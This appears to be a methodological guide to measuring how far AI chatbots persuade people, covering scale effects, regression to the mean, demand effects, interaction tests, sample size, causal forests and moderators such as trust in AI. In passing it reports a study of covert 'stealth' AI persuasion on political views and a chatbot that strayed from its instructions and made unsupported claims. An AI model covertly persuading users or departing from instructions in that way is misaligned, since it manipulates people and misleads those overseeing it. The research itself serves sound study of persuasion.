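Some differences between groups come from the measuring scale. A ceiling effect occurs when people start so close to the top that their scores have little room to rise, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. If an AI would add 10 points to everyone's support for a policy on a 100-point scale, but older people start at 95 and younger people at 70, the survey will record an effect of 5 points for the older group and 10 for the younger one.

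Likelihood of voting is an extreme case, because at least half the participants in the American election experiment were already at 100, the top of the scale, before the conversations began. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump AI finished 4.0 points above those who talked to the pro-Harris AI. Among those who started at 100, the gap was only 0.8 points. The corresponding gaps for Harris supporters were 5.2 and 0.5. Nobody who started at 100 could rise, so a gap could appear among them only if people fell further after talking to the other side's AI than to their own side's. The small gaps therefore do not show that committed voters resist persuasion.

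The same problem affects comparisons between persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly high initial agreement (the 75th). The researchers note that this difference may be partly because people who agreed more at the start had less room to move.

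One check is to repeat the comparison among people who had room to move in either direction. Another is to count how many people crossed an important threshold, such as switching sides. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that a move from 100 to 98 concedes little, and asked how many participants had switched sides. Counting switches avoids giving weight to tiny concessions, but it ignores anyone who moved a long way without switching.

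### Regression to the mean

A rating reflects a person's usual view plus passing influences, such as their mood or a careless movement of the slider. People who give an extreme answer are more likely than others to have had these influences push them outwards. Their next answer therefore tends to be closer to the average, even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the simplest model, people whose first rating is x will have an average second rating of

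μ + ρ(x − μ),

where μ is the average rating in the population and ρ is the correlation between the two ratings when nobody tries to persuade anyone. If μ is 50 and ρ is 0.8, people who first answered 90 will average 82 the second time, and people who first answered 60 will average 58.

This can look like persuasion when the AI argues against each participant's first answer. The people who started at 90 seem to have moved 8 points towards the AI's side and those who started at 60 only 2, so a researcher who looked only at changes over time might conclude that extreme views are easier to shift.

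The Canadian experiment in the *Nature* study shows how misleading such changes can be. Among supporters of Mark Carney who talked to the pro-Carney AI, those who started below 100 on likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points, while those who started at 100 fell by 1.2. Random variation alone would move the two groups in these directions, and those at 100 could only stay put or fall, so the changes don't show that the AI made hesitant supporters more likely to vote and committed ones less likely. The difference between Carney supporters assigned to the pro-Carney AI and those assigned to the AI that favoured his rival, Pierre Poilievre, was only 0.45 points, with a confidence interval from −1.75 to 2.65.

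A randomised comparison group removes this problem if researchers compare people with the same starting answers, because their answers will drift back towards the average equally in both groups.

### When a scale is less reliable for some people

A scale is reliable if people whose views have not changed give consistent answers. It may be less reliable for people who are reading in a second language or rushing through the survey. If an AI raises support for a policy by 20 percentage points in two groups, but a random 10 per cent of the yes-or-no answers in one group are reversed, the recorded effect in that group will be only 16 points, because each reversed answer cancels out a correct one.

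Random error can also distort comparisons between effects expressed in standard deviations. A 5-point effect equals 0.25 standard deviations in a group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If extra random error raises the standard deviation to 25 in another group, the same 5-point effect equals 0.20 standard deviations. Reporting the effect in points as well prevents readers from mistaking this gap for a difference in persuasion.

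Researchers can reduce random error by averaging several questions, as the *Science* experiments did with three ratings of each policy. They can also estimate reliability separately for each group from the two sets of answers in the neutral condition. Costello and colleagues recruited from an online marketplace with many inattentive and automated respondents, so they screened people in several stages before random assignment. Screening before assignment keeps the comparison fair, but the results cover only people who pass.

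### Do participants say what researchers want to hear?

After nine minutes with a chatbot that keeps praising a policy, a participant who sees the same question about that policy again can probably guess what the study is about. Some participants may then raise their rating to be helpful. This is a demand effect, a change in answers caused by participants guessing what the researchers want.

Experiments testing whether participants answer as they think researchers want have mostly found small effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told randomly chosen participants about the researchers' aims. This information did not alter the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently alter them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects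 in Three Online Psychology Experiments* also found no evidence of such effects, with 2,254 participants.

Another approach is to induce experimenter demand deliberately and measure how far answers move. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) did this in 11 standard tasks and used the results to bound ordinary demand effects. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concluded that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

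Small demand effects matter more when the effect under study is small. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use demand to produce false results. Strong pressure did not remove or reverse real effects, but it sometimes created false ones in larger online samples. Demand could also create false differences between groups. In the working paper behind the 2018 article, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) found that sensitivity to demand varied with gender, attentiveness and the source of participants.

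These findings also may not apply to a long conversation with an openly partisan AI. The earlier experiments mostly used brief statements about what the researchers expected, whereas a chatbot can repeat its case and answer objections for several minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on trying to persuade them. They also answered the same three questions on universal basic income immediately before and after the chat. Both conditions make a demand effect more likely. If demand accounted for 0.13 of the 0.36 standard deviations in that experiment, the remaining 0.23 would still be almost seven times the effect of the covert arguments. But it is uncertain whether 0.13 is a large enough allowance for demand in this kind of conversation.

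People may also resist an AI when they recognise its aim. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their side made it less persuasive. Experimenter demand could therefore raise the measured effect among people who want to help the researchers, and open partisanship could lower it among people who distrust the source.

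One way to check whether participants mean their answers is to measure actions that require them to give something up, such as donating part of a bonus or signing a petition with their email address. Participants are less likely to do this just to please the researchers than they are to move a slider on a survey. They still might, because they may feel watched and would give up only a few pence or a signature.

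Delayed measurement is another check for demand effects, since the wish to please should weaken once the conversation is over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* still found a small effect on attitudes five to ten months later, which politeness alone can't easily explain. The rest of the original effect had gone by then, but this does not show that it was a demand effect, because people can sincerely change their minds and later change them back.

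Researchers can also disguise the outcome survey, for example by sending it a week later under another project's name, with the important question among twenty on other subjects, so that participants do not connect it with the chatbot. This requires some deception, which the researchers should explain afterwards. They could test the effect of expectations more directly by telling a random half of participants that the researchers expect the conversation to change their minds, and the other half that they expect no change. The difference between the halves would show how much expectations can change answers after a long AI conversation, which brief cues in other kinds of experiment cannot establish.

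## Estimating differences in effect between groups

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by 12 points among people who trust it and by 4 points among people who do not. Each effect is a difference between a persuasion group and a control group, so the 8-point gap is a difference between two differences. This makes the gap much harder to measure than either effect alone.

### The interaction model

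Researchers usually estimate the gap by fitting one equation to everybody's answers:

Y = a + bT + cX + dTX.

Y is a person's final rating. T is 1 if the person had the persuasive conversation and 0 if they had the neutral one. X is 1 if the person trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0 otherwise. The product TX is 1 only for trusting people who had the persuasive conversation. Each combination then has its own average:

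| Group | After the neutral chat | After persuasion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not trust the chatbot (X = 0) | a = 50 | a + b = 54 | b = 4 |
| Trust the chatbot (X = 1) | a + c = 56 | a + b + c + d = 68 | b + d = 12 |

The coefficient d is the difference in effect between the groups, here 8 points, which statisticians call the interaction between T and X. The coefficient c is how much the groups differ without persuasion, and here trusting people score 6 points higher after a neutral chat. Their 14-point lead after persuasion is the sum of these 6 points and the 8 points from d.

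X can also be a measurement with many values, such as age. Then d is the change in the effect for each extra unit of X, assuming that change is constant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening for its arguments. The effect changed by −0.003 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of predicted openings, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.038. Although this estimate is close to zero, the average effect was only 0.034, so the interval includes changes larger than the average effect.

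### Why two separate significance tests are not enough

A common shortcut is to test the effect in each group separately and report that it was "significant in one group but not in the other". This does not test d. Two experiments on a writing tool show how this shortcut can mislead.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants wrote a story with an AI about how an event would affect their own lives. The event was cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 participants) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894). The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured attitudes to the policy and "psychological closeness", meaning how relevant the risk felt to the participant's own life.

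Compared with unrelated writing, the science story raised support for science funding by 0.21 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject (p = 0.047). Among people who knew more, the effect was −0.01 standard deviations (p = 0.90). A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Only the first result is significant, but that is not enough to show that the effect depends on familiarity.

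The gap between the effects is 0.22. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and the published confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.107 and 0.105. Because the two groups contain different people, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.107² + 0.105²) ≈ 0.15.

The confidence interval for the gap therefore runs from about −0.07 to 0.51 (p ≈ 0.14), so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one.

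The shortcut can also miss a real difference. In the satellite experiment, the effect on closeness, relative to unrelated writing, was 1.22 among less familiar people and 0.62 among more familiar ones. Both effects were highly significant, but the gap of 0.60 is nearly four times its standard error, which is strong evidence for a difference.

The same care is needed when a characteristic seems to matter under one treatment but not under another. Costello and colleagues report that women's beliefs moved further than men's when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory (p < 0.001), but found no significant gap when it argued in favour (p = 0.38). To show that the gender gap depends on which side the AI argues, they would need to test whether the two gaps differ.

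### How many people a comparison needs

Take an experiment with N participants, half in each condition, whose answers have standard deviation σ. The average effect is the difference between two means of N/2 people each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as trusting and untrusting people. Each group has only N/2 people, so the standard error of the effect within it rises to 2√2σ/√N. Subtracting one effect from the other combines two independent errors of this size, which multiplies the standard error by another √2:

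√2 × 2√2σ/√N = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

To calculate the sample size they need, researchers choose a level of power, the probability that the experiment will produce a significant result if the effect is real. For 80 per cent power, the true value must be about 2.80 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four in five estimates pass that threshold. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations then requires about 780 participants. Detecting a difference in effect of 0.2 between two equal groups requires about 3,100, and a difference of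 0.1 requires about 12,500.

Comparing effects between two groups takes more participants when the groups are unequal in size. If a share s of participants belongs to one group, the standard error of the difference is 1/√(s(1 − s)) times that of the average effect. This ratio is 2 for equal groups and 3.3 when one group is a tenth of the sample, so the unequal comparison needs nearly three times as many participants for the same precision.

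*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows what this means in practice. The covert arguments moved participants who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021. The effect was almost three times as large in the trusting group, but the p-value for the gap was 0.38, with 2,566 people in the main analysis. A two-sided p-value of 0.38 corresponds to an estimate 0.88 standard errors from zero, which gives the rest of the calculation:

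- Gap: 0.060 − 0.021 = 0.039
- Standard error of the gap: 0.039 / 0.88 ≈ 0.044
- Standard error needed for 80 per cent power: 0.039 / 2.80 ≈ 0.014
- Sample needed: 2,566 × (2.80 / 0.88)² ≈ 26,000

The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters and got 2,566 responses. At that rate, a sample of 26,000 would take about 50 million invitations, but the three states in the study had only 12.1 million voters with usable email addresses.

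The confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.13, so trusting users may have moved much further than the others, about equally far, or somewhat less. The result does not show that trust makes no difference. The figure of 26,000 is only a rough guide for a future study, because the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 0.039. It is better to decide what size of difference would matter in practice and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

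Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for earlier answers. If these correlate at 0.8 with the final answers, adjustment removes 64 per cent of the variance, so 36 per cent of the sample gives the same precision. The eight-week experiment already used this method, and its average effect had a standard error of 0.018. Without adjustment, the standard error would have been about 0.04 for groups of that size and an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. Adjustment improves the precision of the average effect and the difference between groups equally, so the factors of four and sixteen still apply.

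### Percentage points and odds

Whether two effects differ can also depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy from 10 to 20 per cent in one country and from 50 to 60 per cent in another. The effect is 10 percentage points in both, so the difference between the effects, d, is zero on this scale.

Many researchers analyse yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which uses odds instead. The odds of support are the share who support the policy divided by the share who do not. In the first country, the odds rise from 10/90 to 20/80, which multiplies them by 2.25. In the second, they rise from 50/50 to 60/40, a multiple of 1.5. These multiples, called odds ratios, differ, so logistic regression shows an interaction in the same data.

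The model can also show no interaction when the effects differ in percentage points. If the odds ratio were 2.25 in both countries, support in the second would rise from 50 to about 69 per cent, a gain of about 19 percentage points, compared with 10 in the first.

Average support across the persuasion and control groups combined is 15 per cent in the first country and 55 per cent in the second, but this 40-point gap is again ordinary disagreement between the countries, not a difference in effect.

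Percentage points suit someone counting votes or signatures, since 10 points means 100,000 people in every million whatever the starting level. Odds ratios can be useful when groups start near 0 or 100 per cent, where a given number of points may be harder to gain. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish the four underlying percentages so that readers can calculate the effect on the other scale. If a chatbot raises support in one country but not in another, the effects differ whichever scale is used.

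### Causal forests

An interaction test requires the researcher to name a characteristic in advance, but the people who are persuaded most may share a combination of characteristics that the researcher didn't consider, such as being young, trusting AI and knowing little about the subject. Testing every combination is impractical, since twelve yes-or-no characteristics define 4,096 groups.

In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) developed the causal forest for this problem. It adapts the random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Each tree divides people using a series of questions such as "over 45?". In *Generalized Random Forests*, Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016) extended the method and released the software that many researchers now use. The algorithm has five steps.

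1. Predict each person's rating from their characteristics, using a model fitted without that person's data, and subtract the prediction from the actual rating. Do the same for treatment by subtracting the person's probability of assignment to persuasion. Call the remainders, or residuals, Ỹ and T̃.
2. Draw a random part of the sample and divide it into two halves.
3. Use the first half to build a tree. At each step, look for the question that best separates people with a larger treatment effect from people with a smaller one, then repeat within each branch.
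4. Sort the second half into the tree's final groups, called leaves, and use only these people to estimate the effect in each leaf.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many trees and average them.

Subtracting the predictions in step 1 removes ordinary disagreement, the c of the interaction model, so that the trees do not divide people merely because they hold different opinions. Suppose the effect is 10 points and assignment is a coin toss. People who had the persuasive conversation have T̃ = 0.5 and an average Ỹ of 5, while the others have T̃ = −0.5 and an average Ỹ of −5. The effect is the slope of the line between them, which is 5/0.5 = 10. In a leaf with many people, the estimate is

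τ̂ = Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃².

For step 3, Athey and colleagues score each possible split by

(n₁n₂ / n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on each side, n is their total, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects. The software uses a fast approximation to this score. A split into two equal halves with effects of 12 and 4 scores 0.25 × 64 = 16. One that isolates a tenth of the people, with an effect of 17 against 7 for the rest, scores 0.09 × 100 = 9. The forest prefers the first because the second finds a bigger gap but tells us about few people.

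The best way to split people into groups depends on the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment whose effect on survival might vary with smoking, while its effect on length of stay might vary with the hospital. Likewise, a forest built on attitudes towards a petition may be little help in predicting who will sign it.

Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it uses different people to choose the splits and to estimate the effects, as in steps 2 to 4. A search through hundreds of splits tends to pick those where chance has exaggerated the gap in effect between groups, so estimating the gap from the same people would repeat the exaggeration. Using different people avoids this, but leaves each tree with only half its data for each task.

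In step 5, the original method averages the trees' estimates. The later version makes a single estimate, weighting each participant by how often they land in the same leaf as the kind of person in question. For example, the estimate for a 30-year-old who trusts AI is based mainly on participants whom the trees often grouped with such people.

Nobody can check these estimates against observed individual effects, so Wager and Athey instead proved that, under certain conditions, the forest's estimates converge to the true conditional effects as the sample grows. They also proved that the errors approach a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate confidence intervals. Because these results are about large samples, they may not help much in a study of a few hundred people with a dozen recorded characteristics.

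### Checking what a forest has found

A forest gives different people different predicted effects even when the true effect is the same for everybody. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues set out general ways to check such predictions in a 2018 working paper on machine learning in randomised experiments, and causal forest software includes a version of their calibration test. It fits the equation

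Ỹ = αT̃τ̄ + βT̃(τ̂(x) − τ̄) + error,

where τ̄ is the average predicted effect and τ̂(x) is the prediction for a person with characteristics x, made only from trees that did not use that person. If α is close to 1, the forest has the average about right. The coefficient β shows whether the predicted variation is real. It is 1 if the predicted differences are the right size on average, 0.5 if they are twice too large, and 0 if they are unrelated to the actual effects. A β clearly above zero is evidence that effects vary. A β that is not significant may mean only that the forest had too little data to find the variation.

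Another check is to rank people by predicted effect, divide them into quarters and estimate the effect in each quarter by comparing its treatment and control groups. The ranking must not use the same people's outcomes. Suppose the true effect is 10 points for everyone, but chance errors with a standard deviation of 5 points make the predictions vary. The average prediction would be about 16 points in the top quarter and 4 in the bottom quarter. Estimates from a new experiment on the same quarters would average 10 points in both.

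Costello and colleagues fitted one forest to the pooled data from their four experiments and reported strong evidence of variation (p < 0.001). The estimated effect was 39.1 points for the quarter of people who were easiest to persuade and 17.5 for the quarter who were hardest. Each effect is the difference between conversations in which the AI argued for a theory and those in which it argued against it. The forest used only conversations in which the AI complied, so part of the variation could come from refusals. They had registered the forest as exploratory for the first two experiments, but had not registered the pooling of all four.

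To see which characteristics go with larger effects, researchers can calculate the best linear projection. They first give each person a score:

Γ = τ̂(x) + [T̃ / (e(1 − e))] × (Ỹ − T̃τ̂(x)),

where e is the probability of assignment to persuasion. The score starts from the forest's prediction and corrects it with the person's actual answer. A single score is extremely noisy, but in a randomised experiment with known assignment probabilities the average over many people is close to their true average effect, even if the forest's predictions are poor. The researchers then fit an ordinary regression of the scores on all the characteristics. Each coefficient shows how the effect changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same, and it comes with a confidence interval. Regressing the forest's predictions themselves would give intervals that are too narrow, because the averaging has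 already smoothed out much of the uncertainty.

Some studies instead report variable importance, which measures how often the trees split on each characteristic, with more weight on early splits. This is not evidence of moderation, because the trees must split on something, and some characteristic will rank first even if the effect is the same for everyone. Age offers dozens of places to split and gender usually only one, so age has more chances to be chosen. Two closely related characteristics may share the splits, making both look unimportant. The measure also doesn't give the direction of a difference in effect, its size in points or a confidence interval.

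### Reporting many moderators at once

Ashkinaze and colleagues grew a separate forest of 2,000 honest trees for each outcome and comparison group, and published all the coefficients of the best linear projections. The table shows five of the 17 characteristics from the comparison with unrelated writing in the science experiment, which had 644 participants with complete data. Each number is the change in the effect, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the characteristic.

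| Characteristic | Effect on closeness (95% interval) | p | q | Effect on attitudes (95% interval) | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the subject | −0.36 (−0.53 to −0.20) | <0.001 | ≤0.001 | −0.17 (−0.35 to 0.01) | 0.061 | 0.913 |
| Age | −0.21 (−0.37 to −0.05) | 0.010 | 0.084 | −0.18 (−0.35 to −0.01) | 0.039 | 0.913 |
| Tendency to feel distress | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) | 0.018 | 0.099 | −0.09 (−0.25 to 0.07) | 0.262 | 0.913 |
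| Conservatism | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.110 | 0.444 | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) | 0.630 | 0.979 |
| Favourable view of AI | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | 0.297 | 0.684 | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.17) | 0.983 | 0.979 |

The q-values correct for multiple testing. If none of 17 characteristics mattered, each would still have a 5 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05, and with independent tests the chance of at least one such p-value would be 58 per cent. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.003. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5 per cent but misses many real differences.

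Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits only the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant. The standard procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. It then lowers values where needed so that no result has a higher corrected value than one with a larger p-value. Age has the second smallest p-value for closeness, so its corrected value (q) is about 0.0097 × 17 / 2 = 0.08. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a refined version that gives 0.084. Only familiarity passes the usual 5 per cent limit, though a q of 0.084 is still a reason to test age again.

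A q-value depends on which tests the researchers group together. The refined procedure can produce a q below the p-value when many other results in the group are strong. For example, the science story's average effect on attitudes relative to unrelated writing has a p of 0.19 and a q of 0.071, because most of the other 11 results in its group were clearly positive. The correction for moderators covers one outcome in one forest at a time, so it does not account for the eight sets of coefficients across the two experiments.

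Counting all the results gives a rough check on this. The eight sets contain 120 coefficients, about six of which should have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and nine did. Two of the nine are for familiarity, in the same comparison in both experiments, and only these two survive correction. Of the other seven, age is the most promising, because its coefficient for closeness was −0.21 in both experiments. Distress looks more like noise, because its coefficient relative to the expert's story was −0.09 for science and 0.18 for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had planned to pool the experiments in one forest but decided against it, because the correlations between the two sets of coefficients ranged from −0.41 to 0.54.

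The meaning of a null result depends on the size of the average effect. A favourable view of AI had a coefficient of 0.00 for attitudes, but the interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. With 644 people, the study had 80 per cent power only for coefficients of about 0.24 or larger, before any correction for multiple testing. The average effect on attitudes was 0.10, so even if views of AI doubled or cancelled the effect, this analysis would probably not detect the difference. For closeness, the average effect was 0.80 and the precision was similar, so the null results do rule out differences that are very large relative to that average.

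The form of a test can matter as much as its size. In the comparison with the expert's story, the science experiment's effect on closeness was 0.55 among less familiar people and 0.16 among more familiar ones, a gap about three times its standard error. The best linear projection for the same comparison found only a weak relationship with familiarity (−0.09, interval −0.23 to 0.05). Unlike the simple split, the projection assumes that the effect changes steadily with familiarity and holds 12 other characteristics constant. Seeing only one of these analyses would make a reader too confident.

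### Deciding in advance and shrinking the estimates

To avoid choosing between such analyses after seeing the outcomes, researchers can preregister them by publishing a dated plan beforehand. Wager and Athey warn that researchers may otherwise search through many subgroups and report only the most extreme results. For moderators, a useful plan includes the exact question, any cut-off, the outcome and its scale, the test of d, and the tests that the correction will cover. Ashkinaze and colleagues registered two cut-offs for familiarity, at 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and reported both.

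A strict plan can also prevent researchers from finding strong but unexpected differences, which was one of Wager and Athey's reasons for developing the forest. Researchers can register a forest as exploratory and fix its settings and list of characteristics in advance. They can then check the most promising moderator with a single interaction test in a new sample.

Even honest estimates for many subgroups are too spread out when read together, because each contains its own chance error. The variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true effects plus the average squared standard error. The highest estimate in a list is therefore likely to be too high and the lowest too low. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the overall average:

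shrunken estimate = w × (subgroup estimate) + (1 − w) × (overall average),

with w = v / (v + SE²), where v is the variance of the true effects between subgroups and SE is the standard error of the subgroup's estimate. Small subgroups have large standard errors, so they move furthest.

If the estimated effects of 0.060 in trusting users and 0.021 in untrusting users each have a standard error of 0.031, and true effects vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of 0.02, then w is about 0.29. With an overall average of 0.034, the estimates become 0.042 and 0.030, and the gap between them falls from 0.039 to about 0.011. This result depends heavily on the standard deviation of 0.02, which has to be assumed because two groups are too few to estimate it. With dozens of subgroups, researchers can estimate this standard deviation from the data, and shrinkage then gives a much better idea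 of which groups differ.

### Moderators and causes

A moderator must be something the treatment could not have changed. In the comparisons with unrelated writing, Ashkinaze and colleagues also gave the forest four measurements from the writing session: the number of AI suggestions received, the length of the story, the share of suggestions accepted and the proportion of words written by the AI. The subject of the story could affect all four. People who write a long story about delayed medical care may differ from people who write a long story about meeting a celebrity, so comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment. Because the projection adjusts every coefficient for these four measurements, the coefficients for age and familiarity could be distorted too.

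*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a similar case. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure, among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the day before the final survey. The researchers warn against interpreting this result causally, because membership in this group depended on what people chose to talk about after the experiment began.

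Measuring a characteristic beforehand solves this problem but does not show that the characteristic causes the difference in effect. Random assignment identifies the causal effect within each group, but it does not determine which group people belong to. If trusting users change their views more, the reason could be trust, or it could be that they are younger, use AI more often or care less about the policy. Adjusting for age and AI use removes those two explanations but not any that the survey did not measure.

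How much this matters depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to identify the users most at risk can use trust as a warning sign, whatever explains its link to persuasion. But a company that plans to protect users by making them less trusting needs to know that lower trust would reduce the effect. Similarly, even if people who know little about a subject are persuaded more, teaching them about it may not make them harder to persuade.

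To find out whether a characteristic causes the difference, researchers have to randomise it or something that changes it. They could show a random half of participants a report on the chatbot's past errors, then randomly assign everyone to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. In this design, d is the causal effect of the report on how far the chatbot moves people. DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive is evidence of this kind, but it concerns one particular warning, which may change more than trust. Such an experiment also needs as many participants as a comparison of existing groups, because d has the same standard error whether a characteristic or random assignment divides participants in half.

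## Which people are moved more

Trust in AI has more support as a moderator than any other trait, though the main evidence is exploratory. Costello and colleagues fitted a causal forest to their four experiments on conspiracy theories and found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued. Each extra standard deviation of trust was associated with a swing 5.4 points wider (p < 0.001). Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale, using a single statement about generally trusting "AI technologies like ChatGPT". Frequent AI users were harder to move, by 4.2 points (p < 0.001), so the two associations might largely cancel out in someone who trusts AI and also uses it a lot.

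More educated people moved slightly less, by 1.6 points (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked at about ten traits and one p-value just below 0.05 could easily arise by chance. Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with the swing (all p ≥ 0.15). The education result implies a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the estimate for age was equally precise, the true association with age is unlikely to exceed 3 points per standard deviation.

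The estimated swing was 39.1 points for the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least movable. Personal traits may not explain the whole gap, because the forest's inputs also included the conspiracy theory each participant had chosen, the experiment they took part in and the AI model used. The swing varied almost as much between theories as between the quarters, so some people may have been in the bottom quarter because they chose a theory on which beliefs are harder to change.

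### What has replicated

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports two more forests, one for Canada and one for Poland. Both were exploratory and were run after the researchers had seen the main results. The researchers grew each forest on one part of the country's data and estimated the effects on the rest. In Canada, where 766 people had the standard version of the conversation, trust in AI ranked first among 19 characteristics, and effects were larger for people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age ranked first among 18 characteristics, which also included trust in AI, and effects were smaller for older people. Ranking first is a reason to test a characteristic again, but it doesn't prove that the characteristic matters.

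Greater trust has been associated with larger effects in the United States and Canada, on conspiracy theories and on an election. The two findings are not fully independent, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on both projects. The covert arguments in the eight-week study also had a larger estimated effect on trusting users, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a replication. Ashkinaze and colleagues found no clear association between a favourable view of AI and the size of the effect, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

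The evidence on age is mixed. In Poland, AI persuaded younger people more than older people, and the estimates of Ashkinaze and colleagues pointed the same way, but Costello and colleagues found no difference by age. The average ages in Costello's samples were between 46 and 59, which would make it harder to detect a difference between people in their twenties and everyone else. No study has yet clearly retested the finding that frequent users resist persuasion more.

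There is some experimental evidence that trust makes people easier to persuade, rather than just being correlated with persuasion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor. They randomly assigned how often an AI advisor argued for the correct answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate AI 67 per cent of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent. A good record therefore made the AI more persuasive only when participants could see it. But this is trust in one advisor, and the general trust that surveys measure may work differently.

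In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), AI persuasion had less effect on participants after they spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. Changes in trust or in how much they said they knew about AI did not explain the reduction.

Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, resisted persuasion best. None of the eight hypotheses registered for their first experiment concerned this trait. They gave the personality questionnaire after the conversations, and people who had just been talked out of a correct answer may have rated their own thinking less favorably. The finding needs to be tested in a new study that measures the trait before the conversations.

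### Strength of prior belief

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether firm believers move more or less than others. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. An AI disputed the specific claims each person had made. The researchers concluded that denial fell most among the firmest election deniers, but the supplementary analyses suggest that regression to the mean, rather than the AI, explains much of this pattern.

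Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that fraud had changed the election result. In the second experiment, the comparison group debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. In that group, someone who started 20 points above another participant finished only about 16 points above, on average. The higher rating therefore fell nearly 4 points further, even though neither person had discussed the election. The conversations about fraud had an average effect of 3.6 points, so the drift among firm deniers was about as large as the effect itself.

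Comparing people with the same starting answer removes this drift. In the second experiment, the AI's effect then showed no clear relationship with initial denial (p = 0.55). The first experiment compared the AI with one that rejected the person's claim without giving reasons. There, contrary to the headline finding, the effect shrank by about 1.4 points for every 10 points of initial denial (p = 0.03), although a more flexible model of the same data found no dependence. Together, the two experiments show that people with strong views can move, but not that they move further than others.

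Earlier studies differ on whether AI can persuade people who hold a belief firmly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the effect occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, concluded that brief factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs that people hold with high certainty or tie to their party. The study's chatbot strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so weak conversations may partly explain this result.

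Findings conflict partly because extremity, certainty and disagreement with the AI have all been treated as strength of belief. A person can hold an extreme view without being certain of it, or be certain of a moderate view, and either view may or may not match the AI's. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. In the most persuasive conversations, the effect was 26.5 points among those people and 15.9 points overall. The control group rules out regression to the mean as the explanation, but people who disagree with the AI also have more room to move toward its position.

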